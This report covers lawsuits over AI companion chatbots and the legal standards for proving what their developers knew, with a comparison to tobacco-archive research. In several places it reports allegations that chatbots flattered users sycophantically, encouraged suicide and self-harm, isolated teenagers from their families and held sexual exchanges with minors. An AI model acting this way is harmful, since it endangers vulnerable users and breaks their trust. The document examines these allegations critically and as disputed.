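# Internal company evidence that AI companion developers knew of harm

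## AI companions, the harms alleged and why internal records matter

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or widely used for an ongoing personal relationship. People talk to one as they would to a friend, partner or confidant, sometimes every day for months. Since October 2024, bereaved families, injured users and several US states have sued the companies behind these products, chiefly Character.AI and OpenAI. Much of the litigation depends on what those companies knew about harm to their users, and when they knew it. Most of the evidence for this is in internal records, which are unpublished materials a company produces in its work, such as emails, test results, complaint logs and launch approvals.

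### Which products count

Some companies build chatbots, such as Replika, expressly for companionship. Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. It lets users invent characters or chat with versions of real and fictional people. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the lawyers in the first suit against Character.AI, reports in its *Litigation Case Study* that the company marketed its chatbots as "AI that feels alive" and had over 20 million monthly users in 2025.

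OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, and reported in September 2025 that about three-quarters of conversations were requests for practical advice or help with writing. ChatGPT can still be an AI companion under the definition in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), which covers any AI system that provides companionship for a human, whatever its designer intended. According to the paper, people already use ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for social and therapeutic support. Because this definition depends on the user's relationship with the system rather than on its marketing, the same program can be a spreadsheet helper for one user and the closest confidant of another.

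The wide definition affects which evidence can show what a company knew. A company that sells a romantic character expects users to grow attached, because attachment is what it sells. A company that sells a homework helper can say it didn't expect this, so the evidence that counts is how people actually used the product. The company holds most of that evidence.

A 2025 study by the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Knox and colleagues cite the organisation's estimate that 52% use them regularly, at least a few times a month.

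### The harms alleged

The most serious allegation is that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. Matthew and Maria Raine say ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" to their 16-year-old son Adam, who died in April 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

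Allegations of sexual conversation with minors appear mainly in the suits against Character.AI. Nolan describes the first, which concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had sexualised exchanges with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character before he died by suicide. In another, a family alleged that a chatbot encouraged a 17-year-old to hurt himself and suggested that murdering his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

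Dependence is a slower injury, which the plaintiffs attribute to ChatGPT's design. In the petition that led to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lawyers for seven sets of plaintiffs blamed features including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, encouragement to continue the conversation and availability at any hour. They also blamed sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when it should not.

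The plaintiffs often allege isolation as well as dependence. The Raines allege that ChatGPT systematically cut Adam off from the people close to him (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texas graduate student, says the chatbot goaded him into ignoring them before he died.

The alleged harms also include delusions. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, alleges that months of conversation with ChatGPT caused psychosis in two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one. Their lawyers say both are recovering.

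All of these are claims about cause, which is hard to prove. Knox and colleagues count someone as harmed only if that person is worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A chat log shows what a chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened otherwise, and Knox and colleagues present most of the causal links in their paper as hypotheses for others to test. OpenAI disputes causation in its defence in the Raine case.

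### The lawsuits, 2024 to 2026

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, brought the first case. She sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024 (her lawyers give this date; the Center for Humane Technology gives November). On 21 May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of the claims and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output.

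Families in Texas, Colorado and New York also sued Character.AI. In October 2025 the company announced it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with the families. Nolan found no details of the terms and no admission of liability in the court filings. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI separately that month.

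Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first suit of this kind against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their *Complaint* (2025) names the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs in those cases accuse OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that the model was sycophantic and manipulative.

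Lawyers for the November plaintiffs then asked for coordination, a California procedure that puts similar cases from different counties before one judge. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a case over a murder-suicide, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP No. 5431). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, but the signed order lists 12. The judge left out another case because he had no proof that its lawyers had given proper notice.

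The order paused all twelve cases, including the Raines', until a coordination judge took over, and it set no trial date. By August that judge was Ethan Schulman. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he approved four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee to lead the plaintiffs' side, and it names Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. On 1 December 2026 the families were still arguing in San Francisco over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

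A related case in federal court concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to make the case wait for the state proceedings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports his observation that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendants knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. So a memo showing that OpenAI knew some users were suicidal might be of little help to a plaintiff whose relative became violent.

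Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and also alleged a public nuisance. On 14 October 2026 eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, many of them to parents. A secondary charge is that it collected children's data without proper consent. Nine state courts will therefore hear many of the same claims in parallel. A gap between what OpenAI told parents and what its own tests showed would be valuable evidence for a charge of deception.

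Four more individuals or families sued in San Francisco on the same day. One plaintiff is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy and suffering. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect these suits to join the coordinated proceeding.

### What only the developer can see

A family usually has evidence from only one user's account. After Adam Raine's death, his parents searched his phone, found his conversations with ChatGPT and later filed them with their complaint. Those logs are strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote to him, but they don't show how many other users had similar exchanges or whether anyone at OpenAI noticed. The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that the company did nothing. Establishing whether an employee ever looked at those flags would require evidence from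 OpenAI's records and staff.

Researchers outside the company can send test messages to a chatbot and score the replies, or survey its users. But they cannot easily recreate the memory a chatbot builds up over months with one person, and they may have no access to versions the developer has replaced. They also cannot count how many users show signs of distress in their conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, some 1.2 million people, express suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. Producing or checking that estimate requires access to the conversations. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since many of those people may have been unwell before they opened the app. To find out whether it did, a researcher would want to follow the same users over time or compare groups who had different versions of the product, and the developer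 is far better placed to do either.

Decisions to launch are even harder to see from outside. Companies announce release dates, but they usually don't publish the tests staff ran beforehand, the objections staff raised or the name of the person who overruled them. Former employees can describe some of this, and Bernard and Hendrix note that whistleblowers have said OpenAI should be aware of dangers in its products. Still, a recollection years later is weaker evidence than a dated message from the week of the decision, particularly about who had been told.

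### Discovery: allegations, documents and findings

The main legal tool for obtaining such records is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents and testimony. The plaintiffs' lawyers send written requests. The company's lawyers search its systems and hand over what the rules require, or object. Witnesses answer questions under oath in depositions, and a judge settles disputes. In the petition for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers predicted "terabytes" of electronic data and numerous depositions.

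Discovery can be costly for a company even if it wins the case. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that defendants may face expansive discovery into design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments well before trial. Plaintiffs face discovery requests too. OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services and a list of attendees, requests that the family's lawyer called "despicable".

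When plaintiffs can obtain internal records depends on the court. Garcia's case moved into discovery after the judge refused to dismiss it. In California, some of the parties had already begun exchanging material when Judge Murphy paused the cases. He told them to keep negotiating in good faith over the outstanding material but barred discovery motions during the pause, so no plaintiff could ask the court to force OpenAI to hand over a document. Handing a document to the other side also doesn't make it public, and a case can settle before that happens.

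Much of the evidence in these cases is still under seal or has not been produced, so readers need to distinguish allegations from documents, and both from findings.

An allegation is what a party says it will prove. When the Raines sued OpenAI, Tech Justice Law (2025) announced that they "expect to submit evidence" that the company's own safety team had objected to the release of GPT-4o. That statement does not itself provide the evidence. The eighth paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) sorts its claims by source. The state pleads OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else, including what OpenAI's staff privately knew, "upon information and belief", a formula for what a party believes but cannot yet vouch for.

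A document is a record that somebody made at the time. The same Florida complaint quotes private diary entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which became public through a separate lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI. The entries are about whether OpenAI should pursue profit, not about harm to users, so the state is inferring from them that the company knew of danger. Even when a document is about harm, people can dispute who read it and how seriously they took it.

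A finding is a conclusion that a judge or jury reaches after weighing evidence. When a judge refuses to dismiss a case, she decides only that the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. She does not make a finding about whether they are true. The May 2025 ruling for Garcia was of this type, and it allowed her to seek evidence of what Character.AI knew. If the settlement becomes final, no jury will decide that question in her case.

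## What has to be shown to prove that a company knew

When people say that a company "knew", they often don't distinguish between three things it could have known: that its chatbot might harm people, that some of its users were in serious trouble, and that the chatbot had caused or contributed to harm. Each needs different evidence, because a company can know either of the first two without knowing the third.

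If staff write before launch that lonely users might rely too heavily on a companion, they know that dependence is possible. If users later complain that they cannot stop using it, staff know that dependence is happening. They still don't know whether the product is contributing, because people who are already lonely may be more likely to choose a companion. OpenAI's estimate of how many users express suicidal thoughts likewise shows that the company knew some users were in distress, but not that it knew the cause.

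### The six questions

Whether a company knew is easier to assess when split into six narrower questions. No court uses these questions as a test, but the answers provide most of the facts the legal claims depend on.

1. Was the hazard identified? A yes requires a record, older than the injury, in which somebody at the company described this kind of harm. General alarm about AI is not enough. The Florida Attorney General argues that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could do harm partly because its leaders have warned of human extinction, which is poor evidence that anyone foresaw dependence in teenagers.
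2. Was it seen in users? A yes requires evidence from real use, such as complaints or flagged conversations. A test in which staff pretend to be a distressed teenager only identifies the hazard.
3. Did evidence tie it to the product? A yes requires some comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Knox and colleagues suggest randomised trials as one way to test such links. A chat log alone is not enough.
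4. Who with authority was told, and when? The answer needs a name, a date and preferably a sign that the person read the message. A place on a long distribution list is weak evidence.
5. What fix was available, and what was decided? The answer needs a workable mitigation measure, meaning a change intended to reduce the harm, such as an age limit, a session cap or a crisis response. It also needs a record of who adopted, postponed or rejected the measure, and why.
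6. What was the public told meanwhile? The answer needs a dated public statement to set beside the internal records of the same weeks.

### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

A company has actual knowledge of a fact when someone whose awareness the law attributes to the company is aware of it. A leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal appeal. A customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew of the reporting duty if any employee had learned of it in the course of the job.

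The proof consisted of ordinary office documents (a memo to branch managers and head tellers, a branch manual and the instructions on the back of the reporting form) and testimony about an auditor's conversation with the two head tellers. The First Circuit also let jurors consider later events. Investigators told the branch in August 1984 that the withdrawals were reportable, but the bank filed nothing until May 1985, and jurors could treat that delay as a sign of the bank's earlier state of mind. Similarly, a developer's slow response to the first reported death might be evidence of how seriously it had taken the risk before.

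The law treats a company as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed, which is called constructive knowledge. In *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), California's Supreme Court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to keep up with new discoveries. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), a failure-to-warn claim requires that the company knew of the risk or that scientific knowledge generally accepted at the time made it "knowable".

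A developer therefore gains nothing by not reading the research. But under an earlier case, *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), it may defend itself by showing that nobody could have known of the risk from the science available at the time, and research on AI companions is still new. A plaintiff could cite Knox and colleagues, who described 18 potentially harmful traits of companions in 2025, as proof that experts had seen the danger. A defendant could cite the same paper, because Knox and colleagues call most of their causal links speculative. The paper also appeared after Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine had died. With so little published science, a plaintiff may have to prove that the company actually knew of the risk, and the company's own test results are the most important evidence of that.

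Wilful blindness is deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true. The US Supreme Court set the usual test in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Congress had already put a similar idea into the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government, under which "deliberate ignorance" counts as knowledge. That change was aimed at "ostrich-like" conduct by executives who insulate themselves from what their subordinates do, according to a Senate report quoted by the D.C. Circuit in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010). An executive would be wilfully blind if she cancelled a study because she expected it to confirm harm to teenagers, but not if she had simply never thought of the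 study, even through carelessness.

### Whose knowledge counts

A company can know things only through people. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) describes the usual rule, respondeat superior, under which a company is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit.

A junior researcher's knowledge can therefore count as the company's. If her job is to study the chatbot's effects, then by the reasoning in the bank case the company knows what she finds, even if no manager opens her report. The bank's head tellers were not senior either, and the jury convicted the bank while acquitting both of them of aiding the offence.

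California's *Civil Code section 3294* requires a plaintiff seeking punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, to trace the wrongdoing to "an officer, director, or managing agent" who committed, authorised or ratified it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* (2023) defines a managing agent as an employee with enough independent authority that their decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy". That test comes from *White v. Ultramar* (1999). Supervising many people, or having the power to fire them, does not by itself meet it.

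A safety lead at an AI company may understand the danger best and still not be a managing agent, because she may have no power to stop a launch. Horvitz & Levy's *Court of Appeal vacates punitive damages* (2018) describes a suit in which Modesto won $75 million in punitive damages from Dow over dry-cleaning chemicals in the city's groundwater. Dow employed "product stewards" to understand the health and environmental effects of its chemicals and help prepare instructions for customers. The appeal court found no evidence that they had the final say over those instructions, so it held that they were not managing agents and struck out the whole award. (Horvitz & Levy advised Dow on the appeal, and the court did not publish this part of its opinion, so it is not a precedent.) The plaintiff's case is stronger if the safety lead does have the power to stop a launch, so launch-approval rules and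 organisation charts are worth obtaining.

A chief executive is clearly an officer, but a plaintiff still has to show what he knew. Horvitz & Levy describe an employment case in which the executive who made the final decision was a managing agent. The claim for punitive damages failed anyway because there was no evidence that he knew how badly his subordinates had behaved. The Florida Attorney General tries to show what Sam Altman knew by alleging that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production.

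Plaintiffs who have no message to an executive can still use evidence of how the company works to argue that the executive knew. Severson, a law firm, contrasts two California cases. In *Romo v. Ford* (2002), evidence about how Ford's management made decisions let jurors infer that a senior official had approved a defective product. In *Morgan v. J-M Manufacturing* (2021), the plaintiff had no such evidence and lost a $15 million award. According to Legal Newsline's *California asbestos ruling a boost for companies facing punitive damages*, the court in *Morgan* rejected the defendant's size as a reason to relax the burden of proof.

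### Adding up what several employees knew

Sometimes no single employee knows all the relevant facts. Nyquist and colleagues give the example of a company in which employee A certifies to the government that there is no conflict of interest, while employee B knows of a conflict but not of the certificate. Whether the company knew that the certificate was false depends on whether a court may combine what the two employees knew.

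In *Bank of New England*, the trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge could be the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The First Circuit approved the instruction, calling it necessary because large companies compartmentalize knowledge. Otherwise a company could plead ignorance of something its staff collectively understood.

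The D.C. Circuit refused to let employees' knowledge be pooled to prove that a company knew its claims were false under the False Claims Act. Science Applications had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, while also working with companies that had a stake in the subject. The trial judge told jurors to combine what all the employees knew "into one collective pool of information", and they found against the company. The appeals judges objected that jurors could have reached this verdict even if no single employee knew about both the certification and the conflicting work, and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. That would punish a failure of communication as fraud. They threw out the fraud verdict and ordered further proceedings, although they thought jurors could have found knowledge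 without pooling.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. In the bank case there was also testimony that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and let one go unreported because the man was "a good customer", so the proof of intent did not depend on pooling employees' knowledge. Courts have been more willing to combine the facts that different employees knew than to combine innocent states of mind into a guilty one. In 2015 a federal judge in California let an indictment of Pacific Gas and Electric stand although prosecutors had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees. At trial, jurors could find that the company acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. Nyquist and colleagues report that the Justice Department now also disfavours prosecutions that depend on knowledge spread across employees, but that policy does not bind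 families or state attorneys general.

None of these was a product liability case under California law, and it is unclear how far a court would apply their reasoning to a chatbot developer. Suppose one team knows that the model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, and another knows that teenagers have the longest ones. For negligence, the plaintiff has little need to pool the teams' knowledge, because she can argue that a careful company would have put the two facts together. For fraud or punitive damages, she should look for a meeting, report or message in which somebody did put them together. If the company kept the teams apart on purpose, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests that this separation can itself be evidence of deliberate ignorance or recklessness, because it stopped the company from learning the truth.

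### What each claim requires

The table shows what knowledge a plaintiff must prove for each claim. The deceptive-practices row uses Florida law, as the Florida Attorney General describes it in the complaint against OpenAI. The children's privacy rule is federal, and the other rows use California law.

| Claim | Knowledge the plaintiff must show |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for defective design | None |
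| Strict liability for failure to warn | The company knew of the risk, or generally accepted science made it knowable |
| Negligence, including negligent failure to warn | The company knew, or reasonably should have known, of the danger |
| Deceptive practices | None for the violation itself; for civil penalties, the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive |
| Children's privacy (under 13) | None if the service is directed to children; otherwise actual knowledge that it is collecting a child's data |
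| Punitive damages | An officer, director or managing agent knew the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them, or intended injury or fraud |

The first row is the clearest example of liability without proof of knowledge. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a plaintiff can prove a defective design by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would have expected, regardless of what the company knew. This test applies only if a court treats the chatbot as a product, as Florida's lawyers say it should. Internal records can still help with the rest of the claim, for instance by showing that a safer design was available.

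Failure-to-warn claims in negligence and strict liability are similar, but they treat a careful company differently. For negligence, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-1205. Products Liability* (2023) has jurors decide whether the defendant knew or reasonably should have known of the danger, and a company can win if it acted reasonably in not warning. Under strict liability, once the plaintiff has shown that the risk was known or knowable, it doesn't matter whether the company acted reasonably.

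In a deception case, a company can break Florida's law by making a statement that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, even if it believed the statement. Penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation apply only if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Internal test results would be strong evidence of this, provided they contradict something the company said publicly.

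Unless a service is directed to children, the children's privacy rule requires actual knowledge, so proof that the company should have known is not enough. The rule concerns the collection of data without parental consent and covers only children under 13, so it would not have covered Sewell Setzer at 14. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knows younger children use ChatGPT and can get accounts by entering a false date of birth. An internal estimate of how many users are under 13 would be useful evidence, though OpenAI might reply that it did not know which accounts belonged to them.

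Punitive damages are the hardest to win. The plaintiff must present "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning evidence that makes her case highly probable. The company's conduct must also have been "despicable", unless it intended injury or fraud. After a death, relatives generally have to seek punitive damages on behalf of the person who died, because section 3294 allows them in a wrongful-death claim only after a felony homicide conviction.

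Proving that a company knew of a harm does not by itself prove that it deserves punishment. In a case over talcum powder and ovarian cancer, a jury awarded $417 million against Johnson & Johnson and its consumer subsidiary. HarrisMartin's *Calif. Appellate Court Affirms New Trial for JJCI in Talc Case* reports the appeal court's conclusion that internal documents showed the subsidiary knew of the link. But in *Echeverria v. Johnson & Johnson* (2019), the California Court of Appeal found no adequate evidence of malice and upheld an order for a new trial on the rest of the claim against the subsidiary. The parent company was not liable at all, because it had stopped making the powder in 1967, years before anyone studied the link. A plaintiff has to show that each company it sues knew of the harm at the relevant time, which could matter where a chatbot's developer, its parent and its investors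 are separate defendants.

### An invented example: the memo before launch

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI companion developer tests a new model in March by having colleagues play distressed 15-year-olds. In 200 long conversations, the new model discourages the "teenager" from confiding in a parent 24 times, compared with four times for the existing model. The researcher writes a memo warning that the new model could isolate vulnerable teenagers, and proposes a change that would take three weeks. The vice-president for product replies, "Read this. Let's watch it after launch." The company launches the model unchanged in April. In September, a 15-year-old user who has withdrawn from his family injures himself, and his parents sue in California.

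The memo shows that the company had identified the hazard, that a named executive read about it before launch, and that she postponed an available fix. The comparison links the bad replies to the new model. But in March nobody had seen the problem in real users, and the memo doesn't connect the replies to an actual injury.

The staged conversations are good evidence for claims of negligence and failure to warn, because the company can hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable. It might argue that they revealed only a speculative risk, since California's Supreme Court has held that drug makers need not warn of risks that are "merely speculative or conjectural". The parents must also show that a warning or fix would have made a difference to their son.

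The plaintiffs don't need the memo to prove knowledge for a design-defect claim, but they would use it to show that a safer version was three weeks away. The memo helps little with a deception claim until they find a public statement that it contradicts. If the launch announcement promised that the model "encourages teens to talk to their parents", the two documents together would be powerful evidence. The memo doesn't help with a children's privacy claim, because the boy is 15 and the researcher was not writing about data.

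The parents would probably not win punitive damages with this memo alone. They would have to show that the vice-president set company policy rather than carried it out, and that she understood that harm was probable. A two-sentence reply doesn't prove either point. Their case would be much stronger if the company's monitoring in June had found the same replies in conversations with real teenagers, and the chief executive had rejected the fix because it would shorten sessions.

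### The defence: careful companies write things down

A developer accused based on an internal memo warning of a risk can reasonably reply that careful companies look for risks, record them and argue about them. A safety team's job is to imagine what could go wrong, and it may write hundreds of warnings, most of them about harms that never happen. After an injury, the plaintiff's lawyers will pick out the warning that came true. If that memo were enough to prove wrongdoing, a company that never tested its chatbot would be safer in court than one that did, and lawyers would advise their clients to stop testing.

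Alexander (2022), a defence lawyer, argues that scientists can honestly disagree for years about whether a product causes a disease. If the evidence eventually shows that it does, the earlier disagreement does not, in Alexander's view, prove negligence, still less indifference to people's safety. Alexander's example is a case against a talc supplier, in which a man who had used Old Spice talcum powder for years developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The supplier accepted on appeal that it had been negligent, but the California Court of Appeal reversed the punitive damages because the evidence did not show malice, oppression or fraud by any officer, director or managing agent. The court's opinion recounted how the company, the industry, regulators and outside scientists had discussed the issues that the plaintiff said had been hidden.

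The law already takes some account of how a company acted, as well as what it knew. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence*, the essential issue is whether a reasonable manufacturer would have given a warning, so a company can point to a thorough debate and a sensible decision. The trial judge in the bank case likewise told jurors to consider what the bank had done to inform its staff and check that they complied. A developer's best evidence may be the rest of the file, including the follow-up test, the reasons for launching and the date someone reviewed the issue again.

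The defence is much weaker when a company debated a risk but recorded no decision, because its records then show that it understood the danger, but not that it took care. The defence also doesn't explain why executives turned down a cheap fix to protect growth, or why they told parents that the product was safe while their own staff were still arguing about whether it was.

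## How researchers have proved corporate knowledge from document archives

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have used companies' internal documents to work out what those companies knew, first about tobacco and later about opioids, chemicals and oil. Most of those documents became public through lawsuits. If the lawsuits over AI companions also make internal documents public, researchers could analyze them with methods already tested in the tobacco and oil research.

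### From one box to 26 million documents

The first papers came from a whistleblower. According to UC Tech News' *University milesone*, Stanton Glantz, then a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received a box of the leaked documents and asked the university library to preserve them. Glantz (2025), in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*, counts 1,381 documents from the tobacco company Brown and Williamson, totaling about 9,000 pages. He and the library put them on the internet in 1994.

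Researchers published the first studies of internal tobacco industry documents in 1995. The documents covered the industry's promises as well as its products. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large UK-based tobacco company, which showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements, such as marketing codes, were ineffective and promoted them partly to avoid binding rules. An AI companion developer's private assessment of its own parental controls would be the same kind of evidence.

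The UCSF Industry Documents Library opened in 2002 to house the millions of papers that tobacco companies disclosed under settlements with Minnesota and other states. Its director, Kate Tasker, reports in *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review* that it holds over 26 million documents. More than 6 million belong to an opioid archive that UCSF runs with Johns Hopkins University. That archive will eventually include about 4 million documents from Endo, a company that sold billions of opioid pills.

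Tobacco remains the largest collection, with 20 million documents (Glantz, *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*). The library counts the files of the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs as tobacco. By February 2026 it held 4.9 million Juul documents, including memos, focus-group reports and customer support tickets (Glantz, 2026, *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*).

The chemical and fossil fuel collections are far smaller. The UCSF Library opened the chemical collection in 2017. The UCSF Industry Documents Library (2019) announced the fossil fuel collection, which used papers gathered by the Climate Investigations Center. *ucsf makes 299k juul documents public on the internet more to come* (Glantz, 2024) lists 13,065 chemical documents and 1,161 fossil fuel documents as of June 2024. A researcher studying Juul can look for patterns across millions of files, while one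 studying an oil company may have a few dozen relevant memos.

### Where researchers found their documents

Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, searched two medical databases for health studies that took their data from internal company documents. They screened 9,305 records and found 361 such articles, published between 1982 and April 2011. Of these, 325 (90%) used documents from the tobacco industry and 20 used documents from drug companies. In 350 articles (97%), the documents came from litigation. One tobacco study instead used a whistleblower's papers, which were later released through litigation too.

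The drug documents were much harder to find again. Eighteen of the drug articles used documents from lawsuits. Nine of those relied on documents now in UCSF's drug archive, and two on documents available only through the courts. The other seven cited websites as well as court records, but by May 2013 three of them had links that no longer worked. Readers can't check an article's claims about what a company knew if the documents behind it have disappeared.

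Funding also shaped the research. The US National Cancer Institute spent about $23 million on tobacco document studies between 2000 and 2007, and 62% of all the articles both used tobacco litigation documents and had the institute's support. Research on drug documents received little government money.

The percentages are rough because Wieland and colleagues' search found only 337 of the 579 journal articles based on tobacco documents that a UCSF bibliography listed. The review also stops in 2011, before the opioid and Juul documents were released. Still, gaps in the search are unlikely to explain its main result, that outsiders had hardly any internal documents to study unless somebody had sued.

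Only about a fifth of the articles used quantitative data. The rest drew on memos, letters and similar documents. Research on AI companions would probably use more quantitative data, because a chatbot developer can measure its users' behaviour in ways a cigarette company could not.

### Reading an archive step by step

Searching an archive for an obvious phrase can return too many documents to read. In *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, Elias, Hendlin and Ling (2018) studied how Philip Morris privately understood addiction around 2000, when it became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine was addictive. Their first keyword searches produced more than 40,000 results, and restricting the search to Philip Morris still left about 11,000.

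The researchers then used what they had found to refine the next search, a technique called snowball sampling. Searching for the name of an internal committee, the "Addiction Consensus Group", led them to about 700 documents. They stopped when new searches turned up only documents they had already seen. After removing duplicates, irrelevant documents and files they could not verify, they analyzed 153 documents.

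Once a document looks important, the researcher has to establish who wrote it, when, and for whom. When a document was unclear, Elias and colleagues searched for the people and projects it named. They also read the documents with neighbouring Bates numbers, the serial numbers that lawyers stamp on pages they hand over in a lawsuit. Neighbouring documents can help date a draft, for example when its dated covering letter sits next to it.

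A document's recipients matter most for showing who with authority was told. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes describe a private briefing on the greenhouse effect that the scientist James Black gave to Exxon's Management Committee in 1977. Exxon also circulated a 1982 briefing, marked as proprietary, widely among its managers. Without a record of who received them, either briefing would show only what some scientists at Exxon thought.

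Researchers then put the documents in date order, because a warning counts against a decision only if it came first. Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, give an example from the chemical company ICI, which made the weedkiller paraquat. ICI began considering a safety additive in 1968. In 1971 one of its pharmaceutical scientists judged a candidate "not suitable" because it acted too slowly. ICI chose that compound anyway in 1976 and marketed it as a safety feature. If the scientist had written in 1977, his letter would show only that ICI learned of the problem after making its choice.

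Researchers then compare the private record with the company's public statements from the same period. In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the world lacked "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". The company's own scientists had published a prediction in 1997 and reported others in 2001 and 2003. The dates need to be this close because, if a 1982 memo contradicted a 2013 speech, the company could say that its view had changed in between.

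Researchers can also use internal documents to check a company's published science. In *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives*, Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues (2011) compared Philip Morris's internal documents about its additive research with the results it published. They concluded that readers could not take the published research at face value.

Careful researchers also look for documents that count against their conclusions, and they explain how they searched. Elias and colleagues published their main search terms, the months when they searched and their reasons for excluding documents, so another team could repeat the work and challenge their choices.

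### What Philip Morris believed about addiction

Earlier research cited by Elias and colleagues found that the tobacco industry had believed since the 1960s that nicotine was addictive, though the companies denied it in public until around 2000. A Tobacco Institute memo gives a motive, calling addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have" because a company could hardly tell a jury that an addicted smoker had chosen freely.

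Elias and colleagues trace how Philip Morris changed its public position on addiction. In 1994 it told a government advisory committee that smoking was not addictive because it did not intoxicate. In October 1997 it conceded to the Senate Judiciary Committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". Its website acknowledged the evidence in 1999, several weeks after the federal government had sued the industry for deception, and in 2000 the company said it agreed. Philip Morris then argued in court that the government had to prove future fraud, and that the company's new candour ruled this out.

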